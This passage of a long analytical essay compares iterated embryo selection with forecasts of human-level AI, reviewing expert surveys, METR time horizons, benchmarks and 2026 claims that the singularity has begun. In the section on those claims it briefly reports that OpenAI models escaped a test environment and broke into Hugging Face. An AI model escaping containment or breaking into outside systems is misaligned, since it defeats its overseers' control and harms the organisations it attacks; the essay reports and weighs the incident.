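| 4 | 2117 | 2142 | 20 | 9.4 |

Children inherit half of each parent's gain, so with unselected partners the total never exceeds 10 points. In Noema's *Optimized Offspring*, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich also argues that selection will have no lasting genetic consequences unless the wealthy marry only one another. Herasight's in-house philosopher, by contrast, expects repeated selection to open a gap in intelligence between enhanced and unenhanced people. Either could be right, depending on whom the selected children marry, but the effect would not be large before the end of the century in either case.

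Iterated selection starts later but needs only one human generation. In the next table, the faster case starts from the Metaculus date. The other durations are illustrative, except for the five six-month rounds of selection and the nine months of pregnancy.

| Stage | Faster case | Slower case |
|---|---|---|
| First birth from a lab-made egg or sperm | 2033 | 2045 |
| Safety checks, and getting repeated rounds to work | 2037 | 2060 |
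| First birth after five rounds of selection | 2040 | 2063 |
| The first children turn 25 | 2065 | 2088 |
| Children born ten years later turn 25 | 2075 | 2098 |

Even if every earlier step goes well and the first enhanced child is born in 2040, that child would not affect research until about 2065, at age 25. One enhanced researcher would change nothing alone, and it would take perhaps ten more years for there to be a noticeable number of them. A person aged 30 in 2026 would be 69 in 2065 and 79 in 2075. In the slower case, that person would be 92 when the first enhanced children turned 25.

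The faster case rests on an optimistic assumption about safety, that four years is long enough between the first baby from a lab-made egg and the decision to build on the technique. The oldest child would be four by then, and test results at that age are a poor guide to adult intelligence. If regulators waited to see whether the children of 2040 were healthy and intelligent at 18, wider use would begin in 2058, and children born that year would start research in 2083. Better scores, cheaper sequencing and bolder investors can shorten the early stages, but the 25 years from birth to starting research are almost impossible to shorten much, since even a prodigy who started at 20 would save only five.

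### Scores beyond the observed range

Iterated embryo selection would push polygenic scores much higher than anyone has tested. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult ‘polygenic g scores’* found that the relation between score and ability is linear within three standard deviations of the average. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations a round, so the score would be above that range by the third round and more than five standard deviations above average after five.

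Scores also become less accurate as the DNA becomes less like that of the people they were built on. Herasight's score, built on Europeans, kept about two-thirds of its effect among African American children. Each round of iterated selection reshuffles the chromosomes and separates some variants in the score from the nearby variants they stand in for. Researchers would probably have to keep rebuilding the score, and doing so properly requires adults who carry the new combinations. The estimate of 26 points from five rounds is more likely to be too high than too low.

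Using embryos as parents also carries a biological risk. An ordinary parent's genes have already supported development to adulthood, but an embryo's are untested, so a fault that prevents normal development could pass through several rounds unnoticed. Laboratories can detect a wrong number of chromosomes, which causes most miscarriages, but subtler faults might appear only after birth.

### Side effects on other traits

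A genetic variant that raises intelligence may also do harm. Critics of embryo-selection companies cite a genetic correlation between education or IQ and anorexia. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* replies that parents whose child got into Harvard wouldn't worry that her intelligence slightly raised her risk of anorexia, so they have no reason to worry if they chose the embryo for its score. Herasight checked 20 psychological traits in American children and found that a higher score mostly went with better outcomes, including fewer symptoms of attention disorders, and did not go with more autistic traits.

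The reply is convincing for one round of selection, which only picks a child the couple could have had, but not for iterated selection, which aims to produce children that no couple could have had. Herasight's results also come from comparisons between unrelated children, where advantages of family background can make a score look healthier than it is. *Science fictions* adds that, in UK Biobank, the genetic effects on a person's own intelligence were negatively correlated, at −0.59, with those that appear to act through the parents. The essay takes this as a sign that researchers still misunderstand what the scores measure, and doesn't claim that the same genes help children and hinder parents. That misunderstanding is a good reason for caution about relying on the scores for several rounds of selection.

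### How many parents would take part

Few people can use embryo selection today. It requires IVF, which costs about $15,000 in the United States and involves weeks of hormones and minor surgery. About 2–3% of American babies are conceived through IVF, and Gwern doubts that any method requiring it could account for more than about 10% of births. Professional societies have warned that polygenic screening isn't ready for clinics, according to *Ethical and social implications of implementing polygenic embryo screening into clinical care*. In surveys cited by the *Iterated embryo selection* entry, 13–28% of the public approved of screening embryos for intelligence.

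Shulman and Bostrom answer that IVF had similarly low approval before the first IVF baby in 1978, after which opinion changed quickly. Even with that change, IVF still accounts for only that small share of American births nearly half a century later. Lab-made eggs could raise that share by removing the need for hormones and surgery. In KQED's *Parenting of the future*, from the late 2010s, the Stanford law professor Henry Greely predicted that most babies of people with good health coverage would come from lab-made eggs or sperm. He expected this to take 20 to 40 years, or until sometime between the late 2030s and the late 2050s.

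The number of parents who use genetic enhancement matters less if each child gains more. About 0.13% of people have an IQ above 145, or roughly 4,900 of the 3.6 million babies born in the United States each year. If ordinary embryo selection raised the IQ of every IVF baby by 5 points, the number above 145 would rise by about 5%. If iterated selection raised the IQ of 30,000 children a year by 30 points, the number would double, even though those children would be fewer than one in a hundred births. Low uptake is therefore a strong reason to expect little from ordinary embryo selection, but a weak reason to expect little from iterated selection.

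### From higher IQ to faster science

Bostrom has argued that a drug that improved the thinking of the world's ten million scientists by 1% would do as much for science as 100,000 new scientists. The same reasoning applies to genetic enhancement, but it assumes that research speeds up in proportion to ability. Laboratories also need money, equipment and time for experiments, and smarter staff wouldn't shorten a five-year clinical trial. But a few exceptional people account for many of the largest advances, so having more of them could matter far more than the rise in average ability suggests, though nobody has measured whether this would outweigh the limits on laboratories.

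Robin Hanson argues more generally that large improvements seldom come easily, because people make the easy ones first. Evolution gives this argument some support. If one common variant added ten IQ points without any drawback, natural selection would probably have spread it through the population long ago. The variants that remain have effects so small that natural selection hardly acts on them. But iterated selection doesn't need an undiscovered easy gain, because it combines thousands of small ones that already exist in different people. The difficulty lies in the laboratory work.

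Enhanced researchers would also join the workforce only gradually. If careers lasted forty years, doubling the yearly supply of very able researchers from 2065 would raise their total number by half by 2085 and double it only by 2105. If the productivity of American research kept halving every thirteen years, the rate Bloom and colleagues estimated, each researcher in 2105 would produce about an eighth as much progress as in 2065. Doubling the number of researchers would fall far short of making up for that decline, unless the enhanced ones were several times as productive as the people they replaced.

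## How dates for human-level AI moved from 2012 to 2026

Even in the faster case, the first children born through iterated selection would not start research until about 2065. Most recent forecasts put human-level AI decades before that, and the main series of surveys has given an earlier date in every round since 2016. The forecasts still differ widely, largely because they are about different events.

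### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a survey on when "high-level machine intelligence" would exist, meaning a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents included participants in conferences on the philosophy of AI and on artificial general intelligence (AGI), members of the Greek AI society and some of the field's most cited authors. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025), which they reposted online that year, gives median answers of 2040 to 2050 for a 50% chance of such a machine existing and 2075 for a 90% chance.

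AI Impacts has run a larger series of surveys since 2016. They ask about a harder milestone, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), the questions have hardly changed since the first round. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article from Portfolio, reports that researchers saw a 50% chance of reaching this milestone by 2061 when surveyed in 2016, by 2059 in 2022, by 2047 in 2023 and by 2042 in December 2024.

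AI Impacts published the December 2024 answers in September 2026. It had emailed 19,874 people who published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 of the replies. The sample probably includes too few researchers from the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less. That may make the survey's forecast date too late, since in Armstrong's data people working directly on AGI gave earlier dates than other AI researchers.

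The date forecast in 2024 falls within Müller and Bostrom's range from twelve years earlier, but it is for a much harder milestone. Forecasters in 2024 therefore expected faster progress than those in the earlier study.

The predicted wait in the AI Impacts series fell from 45 years to 37, then 24, then 18. If researchers always predicted "twenty years", the wait would not have fallen. All three revisions made the date earlier. Good forecasters should revise in both directions about equally often, because they should already have allowed for any change they could foresee. Three revisions in one direction could be chance, but they suggest researchers have been slow to respond to progress.

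### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts also asks when every occupation will be fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so this date should be no later than the date when machines can do every task. In the 2024 survey, however, it was 2098, 56 years later.

The gap already existed in 2022, when the survey date for every occupation was 2164, compared with 2116 in the 2023 survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, explains the later date for full automation by saying that it also requires economic deployment. That explanation doesn't fit the survey question, which is about whether machines could do the work, even if employers don't use them.

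*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the preprint on the 2023 survey, points to differences in how AI Impacts asked the two questions. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations followed several questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher. Someone who has just thought about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date than someone who has thought about tasks in general. AI Impacts doesn't know how much of the gap these differences explain.

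A person aged 30 in 2026 will be 46 in 2042 and 102 in 2098, so the wording alone can determine whether the forecast for human-level AI falls within that person's lifetime. Neither date should be treated as precise, because a change of wording can move the forecast by half a century.

### A date that applies only if AGI arrives

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the Forecasting Research Institute's April and May 2026 survey of its panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in the industry and superforecasters (people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments). The survey used a demanding definition of AGI, a system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave a date of 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047.

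Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and a reader who misses this condition will take 2050 as the year by which experts think AGI is as likely as not. The panel's median chance that most of its members will agree AGI exists before 2100 was 80%. Half of 80% is 40%, so the overall chance by 2050 is about 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% only when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, some years later. (This is approximate, because multiplying two medians need not give the median forecaster's own answer.)

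The same date would mean something very different from a forecaster who thought AGI was less likely to arrive. A sceptic who gives AGI a 10% chance this century could also name 2050 as the median date if it arrives before 2100, while giving it only a 5% chance by 2050.

### Forecasting platforms and a newer poll

In July 2026, Metaculus forecasters expected the "first general AI system" in October 2032. To qualify, a single system must pass a long Turing test that includes images and sound, assemble a model car, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming. They expected a weaker system in August 2028. That system must pass a text-only Turing test and a few other tests, but it doesn't need a robot. These criteria are clearer than "every task", but a machine could meet them and still be unable to do many jobs.

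In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% thought it already existed, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years. The median answer was therefore three to five years, or 2029 to 2031. More than half thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. The poll is small and hard to compare with surveys that didn't offer "already" as an answer.

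### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project is a small group of forecasters best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. The group has since moved its dates later and then earlier again. In *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る*, Isshiki (一色) reports that the December 2025 version of the group's model gave May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers if it had to choose. Isshiki attributes the delay to limits on electricity, data centres and chips.

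By April 2026 the dates were moving earlier again. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

In the latest update, the 10 November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. They mean AI so good at research that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers without AI. Their simpler extrapolations put its arrival between July 2027 and mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

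The main cause was a 5 November report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* summarizes METR's finding that AI progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. The project's forecasters inferred from the report an acceleration so large that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given it less than a 4% chance. Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

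This revision depends heavily on one report about one company, though a large revision is reasonable after a large surprise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes the same evidence very seriously but is more cautious. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He also complains that people should have updated their views months earlier, when the companies were describing their progress.

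### The forecasts side by side

| Forecaster | Answers from | Sample | Event | 50% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 170 | most professions, as well as a typical person | 2040–2050 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 352 | every task, better and more cheaply | 2061 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 738 | the same | 2059 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 | the same | 2047 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | 1,580 | the same | 2042 |
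| AI Impacts | December 2024 | part of the same survey | every occupation fully automatable | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | expert panel | better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | superforecasters | the same | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | about 1,900 | a set of tests, one of them with a robot | 2032 |
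| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 | a wide range of intellectual tasks | 2029–2031 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | the project's own forecasters | superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |

The earliest date is for AI research alone, and a machine could reach that milestone while still failing at many other kinds of work. The forecasters also had different evidence, since those who answered the AI Impacts survey in December 2024 had not seen the systems released in the next two years. People who chose to join a forecasting project about AI are also a self-selected group.

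### How METR measures a time horizon

Many of the recent forecasts rely on the time horizons that METR measures. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts a task's length in human working time, so a system that finishes a ten-hour task in ten minutes still gets credit for ten hours. The tasks are mostly in software. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method:

1. People with relevant skills attempt the tasks, and METR records how long they take.
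2. Each AI system attempts each task about eight times.
3. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the system's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. It has the same S shape as logistic growth, but here it describes how success falls as tasks get longer.
4. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

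Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon (the value of t at which the chance of success is one half), and b sets how quickly that chance falls as t increases.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates for five systems. The table adds the figure for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026.

| System | Date | 50% time horizon |
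|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The horizon grew 180-fold in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, doubling on average about every 4.7 months.

A 50% success rate is too low for most jobs, and the horizon shrinks quickly as the required rate rises. Mythos had an 80% horizon of about 4 hours. If its 50% horizon was 16 hours, its success curve implies that doubling the length of a task halves the odds of success. The same curve gives a 90% horizon of about 1 hour 50 minutes and a 99% horizon of ten minutes. The 99% figure is rough because a few faulty tasks can change the result a lot at such high success rates.

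### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

METR can estimate the task length at which a system's success rate falls to 50% only if the system fails enough tasks. By 2026 the best systems were solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, and METR considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable. Lee reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. That range spans almost four doublings, or about fifteen months of progress at one doubling every four months.

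The data on human completion times are also weak for long tasks. In its January revision, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the rest. It also found that the growth rate depended somewhat on which tasks it included.

Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its peers. If those people were twice as fast as typical experts on every task, every horizon would be half its true value, but the doubling time would be unchanged. A bias that differed between short and long tasks would be more damaging, because it would distort the doubling time too.

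Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found a different problem. Tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. A system can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with far less improvement than it needs to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Most of the step from GPT-4 to o1 falls within that range, so it probably looks larger than it was. The growth from 40 minutes to 12 hours in the next fourteen months is above that range, so this problem does not explain it.

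In November 2026, METR extended its tests and reported on AI systems then available to the public (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but the systems were weaker at judgment than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. The systems were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

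### How long hard benchmarks lasted

Progress on other tests has been equally fast. In July 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute, launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of 50 very hard mathematics problems. The best system at the time solved about 5% of them. Epoch later corrected errors and reduced the set to 43 problems. In September 2026, fourteen months after the launch, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that it no longer distinguishes between the best systems.

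ARC-AGI-3 tests AI systems in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. The best AI score at its release in March 2026 was about 0.5%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software that the ARC Prize Foundation uses to compare systems, and 99.9% with software that included context-management features OpenAI had designed. The 62.7% score is the fairer comparison, and by that measure AI had not quite solved the test after six months.

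Both results are strong evidence against the idea that AI systems only repeat what they have seen. They are weaker evidence that AI can do people's jobs, because a computer can check whether a system has solved an ARC-AGI-3 environment or found the right number, and much human work can't be checked that way.

### Extrapolating to one working month

In 2025, METR extended its trend to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Infobae's *Inteligencia artificial* (2025) gives the result as late 2028 to early 2031. The same calculation can now start from the March 2026 horizon of 16 hours, which is about 3.4 doublings short of 167 hours (167/16 ≈ 10.4 ≈ 2^3.4). Multiplying 3.4 by the doubling time gives the wait. The table also includes a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours) and a one-month horizon at 80% success, starting from 4 hours.

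| Target | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% success | 3.4 | May 2027 | March 2028 |
| One month at 80% success | 5.4 | January 2028 | May 2029 |
| One year at 50% success | 7.0 | July 2028 | April 2030 |

All six dates fall within the next four years, but they depend on several assumptions:

- The starting value is right. If the true horizon in March 2026 was 8 hours, every 50% date moves later by one doubling, which is four or seven months.
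- The doubling time stays the same for years, whatever happens to spending on computers.
- Tasks that take people a month differ from one-day tasks only in length. A month of research may also require choosing the problem and noticing when a plan has failed.
- Success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work.
- A long enough horizon amounts to human-level AI. Nobody has shown what length would be enough. Lifland and colleagues found it unclear which horizon corresponds even to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does, and in August began using other methods.

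The last assumption is the weakest. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* argued in response to METR's first results that a trend in software tasks doesn't show that AI will be able to replace most workers when the trend line reaches month-long tasks.

### Performance on ordinary work

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* made the most detailed case against the short dates in November 2026. Naam, who argued in 2014 that designing a mind gets harder as its intelligence rises, uses data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI. At an 80% success rate, he finds a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale were 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as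 Google's, and he says the gap is growing.

Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the code. Naam notes that someone who works on it every day may be up to ten times faster, and a tenfold difference would reduce the gap from a factor of 33 to about three. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also estimates that horizons on randomly chosen tasks inside AI companies are two or three times shorter than on METR's suite, but reports no sign that this difference is growing quickly. Researchers also choose which tasks to give AI systems, and if they give better systems harder tasks of the same length, the horizon will rise more slowly than ability does.

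By contrast, Redwood found that on software tasks whose results are cheap and easy to verify, the 50% horizon seemed to be about twenty times as long as on METR's suite. A horizon of 16 hours on the suite would then mean about 320 hours on such tasks, but only 5 to 8 hours on ordinary tasks inside an AI company.

Naam's low starting point delays the one-month horizon less than his claim that growth is slow. Going from 16 minutes to one month of work, or 167 hours, takes 9.3 doublings. If the horizon doubled every four months from October 2026, it would reach 167 hours in late 2029. If it doubled every seven months, it would get there in early 2032. If each doubling took two years, it would get there in about 2045, when someone aged 30 in 2026 would be 49. That is still within most adults' lifetimes, but far too late for the forecasts of 2027.

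Witkin gives reasons why ordinary work is harder than a test. METR's original tasks were scored automatically, involved no other people or AI agents, seldom required a system to economize on a limited resource, and rarely penalized a single mistake. Companies train AI by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best where a computer can recognize success. METR's November results on judgment fit this explanation, but they don't show how long the weakness will last.

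### Limits on computing and power

The trend may also slow because companies cannot keep increasing the computing they use. A forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast doubling of 2024 and 2025 came from a rapid expansion of reinforcement learning, which had used little computing until then. If a training run uses 100 units of computing, one of them for reinforcement learning, increasing that part tenfold raises the total by only 9%. Another tenfold increase raises the new total by 83%, and a third makes it more than five times as large. The post therefore predicted slower growth from 2026 or 2027, though it still gave a median estimate of three years until AGI.

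In *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He lists a worldwide shortage of computing power around 2028 among the reasons for a later date. Power plants, data centres and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage could last for some time even if companies had the money. The shortage would slow progress most if better algorithms also depend on having more computers for experiments, as Cunningham and colleagues suspect.

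Alexander also expects a delay between the technology and its effects. He gives a 50% chance that AI will take less than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to doing half of all knowledge work. For comparison, he estimates that personal computers took about twenty years to go from being invaluable in most jobs to being common in them.

### What recent errors say about the median forecast

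The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is the best evidence that a wide range of informed people still expect a long wait. But its experts' median forecasts have been too cautious about benchmarks, and the institute concluded in 2026 that the experts were substantially underestimating progress. Respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey may have made a similar mistake. They gave AI at least an even chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch by 2028, and the same for fine-tuning a language model by itself. The software tasks that AI systems were completing by early 2026 suggest that both abilities came early.

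By contrast, the boldest forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. Naam points out that a chart published with *AI 2027* projected that AI would complete software tasks several months long by late 2026. He cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, that the best available systems could manage tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

Underestimating progress on a benchmark is also a different error from underestimating progress toward AGI. A panel member could have wrongly expected FrontierMath to last three more years and still be right that most jobs won't be automated before 2050. But if researchers keep revising their dates as they have since 2016, the difference will disappear quickly. AI Impacts' 50% date moved from 2061 to 2042 in about eight and a half years, or 2.2 years earlier per year. At that rate, the predicted date and the current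 date would coincide in 2030. Most of the movement came between 2022 and 2023, so the rate shows how far opinion has shifted but is a poor way to choose a date.

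## Whether AI has begun to improve itself

In 2026 several technology company leaders stopped forecasting the singularity and said it had already begun. Few of them defined the word, so judging the claim means choosing a definition and then looking at how much AI contributes to AI research.

### Who said that it had begun

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a similar claim in June 2025 in his essay *The Gentle Singularity* (Altman, 2025), which opens with "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Kahn (2025), in *Past the event horizon?*, reported a heated debate about it on social media. The rest of the essay is more cautious. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, points out that Altman described only a "larval version of recursive self-improvement" and distinguished it from a system that updates its own code entirely by itself. Mowshowitz expects the transition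 to go badly by default, so his main objection in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity* was to Altman's reassuring tone.

The 2026 statements were blunter:

- On 20 May, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was standing "in the foothills of the singularity". He called the progress of AI agents a dress rehearsal.
- On 22 July, Elon Musk posted on X: "We are in the Singularity".
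- On 25 July, Altman said on the podcast *Relentless*: "We are now, like, in the singularity. This is the moment."
- On 19 August, Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, told investors that 1 January had been the "beginning of the singularity".
- On 17 October, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and World Bank in Bangkok: "The singularity is here."

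Altman spoke days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) quotes him as expecting the singularity to be "incredible, hugely positive, awesome for the world". *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk was replying to a post about recent advances that mentioned the same break-in.

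The Collisons' letter, first reported in Primack and Lawler's *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (2026), used the term in a different sense. According to Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*, they called it vague and possibly overused, and cited a sharp rise in the creation of new firms. The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) reasonably interprets this as a claim about an economic turning point. New firms are easy to count, but their number could rise sharply without any machine surpassing human intelligence.

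Clark based his claim on AI's growing contribution to mathematics, physics and biology. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* reports that he also cited an extreme scenario by Anthropic's economists, in which annual US output rises from $30.77 trillion to about $44 trillion by 2030. He admitted that this sounded "very outlandish", according to Report's *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (2026). Over four years, that rise works out to about 9.4% a year, which would double the economy in just under eight years. That is only about twice as fast as it doubles now, and far slower than Hanson expects with superhuman machines. ABC Color's *Anthropic aboga por compartir mecanismos de seguridad a falta de regulación común* (2026) reports that the head of the IMF, in a speech ahead of the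 meetings, said AI could add up to half a percentage point a year to world growth.

### The replies

Asked whether the singularity had arrived, Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said "No, and nor does Altman", according to TechCentral. He meant that Altman did not believe it had either, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The same objection applies to Clark, because four days before his speech, Exame's *IA pode começar a melhorar a si mesma antes do esperado* (2026) reported that he expected recursive self-improvement to become possible in 2027.

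Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who studies the risks of AI, replied that "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Bostrom saw "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement but thought current systems lacked continual learning. In The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, he compared using them to working with a brilliant recruit who is always on their first day. He also likened the singularity to falling into a black hole, because a person crossing the edge notices nothing special.

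The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that none of the executives had defined what they meant. He said that people could still shut the systems off and that no singularity would come this decade. His complaint about definitions is fair, but his forecast needs a separate argument. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, dismissed talk of the singularity as "made up". This is compatible with his statement in March that human-level AI had effectively arrived, because human-level AI need not lead to an intelligence explosion.

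Good's argument does not require AI to set its own goals, because an entirely docile ultraintelligent machine could still design a better one. Some critics therefore use the wrong test. Brian Jackson, an analyst at Info-Tech Research Group, said that in a real singularity AI would set its own goals, which it did not do in the Hugging Face attack. The attack is also poor evidence for Altman's side, since an AI can escape from a test without building a better AI.

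### The claim under three definitions

| Definition | Observation that would satisfy it | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Good: intelligence explosion | AI designs a better AI without people, the successor does the same, and the gains keep coming | people still direct the research |
| Vinge: greater-than-human intelligence | a machine outthinks the ablest people in the work that drives technology, and informed people can no longer foresee the next few years | superhuman at some tasks, weak at others |
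| Kurzweil: the 2045 threshold | a year's new computers have a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and people have merged with machines | nineteen years before his date |

Good's definition comes closest to what the AI companies are trying to measure. TechCentral asked two South African experts, who both accepted recursive self-improvement as the test but disagreed about whether AI had passed it. Steven Boykey Sidley, a partner at an investment firm, said it had, because Claude would design and write the next Claude with only peripheral human oversight. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist, would not confidently say that it had. Sidley was predicting what a future model would do. Anthropic had disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, but designing a successor also involves choosing its architecture, its training data and the tests it must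 pass.

Vinge's definition is harder to apply because AI does not improve evenly. Two University of Sydney professors quoted in The Week argue that people and machines aren't progressing along a single scale. A system might surpass every mathematician while failing at things a child can do. Altman expects the change to be gradual and increasingly routine, which is nearly the opposite of a horizon beyond which nobody can see. Anthropic also still plans far ahead. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that the company has $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases, and that much of the later spending extends through 2045.

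The claim is easiest to rule out under Kurzweil's definition. He estimates that the computers built in a single year will not match the combined computing power of all human brains until the early 2030s, and he does not call even that the singularity.

### What the companies measure

In September, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads". In August the share was 26% (Campbell, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, 2026), up from under 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude leads the work under human supervision, a level Anthropic calls AL4. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously (EconoTimes, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work*, 2026).

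The rise is too large to dismiss, but it probably overstates how much better Claude became. If many tasks were just below the level in February, a modest improvement could have lifted them all above it by August. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings.

Anthropic has published two results on single tasks. When it asked models to speed up the code that trains a small language model, Claude Mythos Preview made the code run about 52 times as fast on average. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* adds that Claude Opus 4 averaged a 2.9-times speedup in May 2025 and that a person needs four to eight hours to reach a four-times speedup. On a safety research problem, Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a baseline and the best possible score, while two researchers closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the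 problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models were still much worse at choosing goals.

OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that completes well-defined research tasks of a few days' length under human direction. By OpenAI's own measurements, more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours still needed a person to intervene. A system that works under human direction does not form the loop that Good described.

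### Tests of research judgment

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave research questions from two unpublished projects to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects rejected both results. Two cases are a very small sample, but each was a whole research problem, and the judges knew the questions well.

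A test called TasteVal measures judgment on a smaller scale by giving each AI model a defined problem in AI development and asking it to suggest experiments. The same programming agent runs every model's experiments and returns the results for the model to interpret. The researchers compared 20 models with the best attempts of 24 specialists on eight problems. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the human reference result with 2.3 times less computing for experiments.

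Exame reports that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Improvement in the quality of the final results did not speed up in the same way, and quality took an estimated 14.6 months to double. None of the systems had to choose a scientific problem worth studying or train a successor. TasteVal also used problems that give quick results, so it shows that the systems got better at choosing experiments within a problem, but not whether they have the ability that Kirgis and colleagues found lacking.

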